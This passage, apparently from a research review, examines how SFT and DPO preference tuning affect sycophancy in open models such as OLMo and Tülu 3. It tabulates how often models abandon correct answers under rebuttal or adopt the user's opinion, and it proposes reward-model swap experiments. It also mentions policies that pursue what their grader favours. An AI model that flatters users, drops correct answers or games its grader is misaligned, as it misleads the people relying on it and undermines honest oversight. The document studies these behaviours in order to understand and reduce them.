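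The correlation doesn't show which difference the policy learned. Larger models in this experiment tended to be more sycophantic, so two writers that differed greatly in sycophancy usually also differed greatly in size and ability. The policy may have learned to resemble larger models in general, including their tendency to give way to objections.

### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less when the same models are compared on the same kind of behaviour. The table shows what happened between SFT and the end of DPO.

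| Behaviour | OLMo | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under forceful rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Abandons a correct answer after a short challenge (Blank and colleagues) | 12% → 32% | Slight fall |
| Abandons a correct answer after a plain objection, at equal firmness (Yao and colleagues) | Rise (OLMo 2) | Fall |
| Adopts the user's opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
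| Validates the user and avoids direct guidance (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

DPO increased every behaviour in the OLMo models. In Tülu 3, it made the model less likely to abandon an answer in all three studies, but more likely to adopt an opinion. Since two sets of preference pairs had opposite effects on the same behaviour, "preference tuning" is evidently too broad a label for the cause.

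How sycophantic models appear before RLHF also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models abandoned 59–78% of their correct answers, whereas most of the pretrained models Yao and colleagues tested rarely gave way to a plain objection. The first test used free-form answers and rebuttals that grew to include arguments and citations, while the second used single-letter answers and one sentence of doubt. Continuing a text in line with a persuasive argument is a different behaviour from giving in to mere disapproval, so neither measurement can replace the other.

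The open pipelines also lack the separate reward model that Sharma and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues blame for sycophancy, because SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu 3 used DPO or a related method for preference tuning. Small increases in sycophancy in those families don't show how much PPO against a learned reward model would add, or how sycophantic a model trained on thumbs ratings would be.

Finally, supervised fine-tuning may carry the effects of earlier RLHF. Much of the SFT data in these open recipes comes from frontier models that had already gone through preference tuning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI likewise describes fine-tuning on answers written "by humans or existing models". If a model trained with RLHF writes the SFT examples for a second model, the second can be sycophantic before its own RLHF begins. A checkpoint comparison would then attribute to SFT a bias that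 came from the first model's reward model. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that a dataset of human preferences scored lower on their sycophancy direction than either the SFT or the preference data. This is compatible with the idea, but one dataset can't establish it.

### The swaps still missing

Each of these experiments held an important factor fixed. Sharma and colleagues changed the input to one reward model and trained no policy on the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the rubric but kept the same judge. Blank and colleagues changed the preference pairs for DPO and tested only one form of sycophancy. BiasReducer's edited reward heads come closest to a swap of learned reward models and lowered flattery in two policies, but the original and edited models shared a base model and preference data.

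None of these teams trained one SFT policy with reinforcement learning against learned reward models that differ in both labels and base model, then measured several forms of sycophancy in the resulting policies. A useful experiment would train reward models on every combination of two base models and two preference datasets, one in which people judge answers to their own prompts and one with independent judges. It would also include a random-reward run and several seeds for each reward. The experimenter would compare the policies at similar KL and report influence separately from firmness, since either can change the rate of abandoned answers. The experimenter would still misread a policy that pursues whatever it believes its grader favours. Identifying such a policy takes the belief-changing test that Højmark and colleagues used.

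Experimenters also need to swap the starting policy. They could fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on answers written by people and another on answers to the same prompts written by an RLHF-trained assistant, then train both against the same reward model. If the second copy is more sycophantic before reinforcement learning and stays so afterwards, part of what checkpoint studies attribute to SFT comes from the reward used to train an earlier model.
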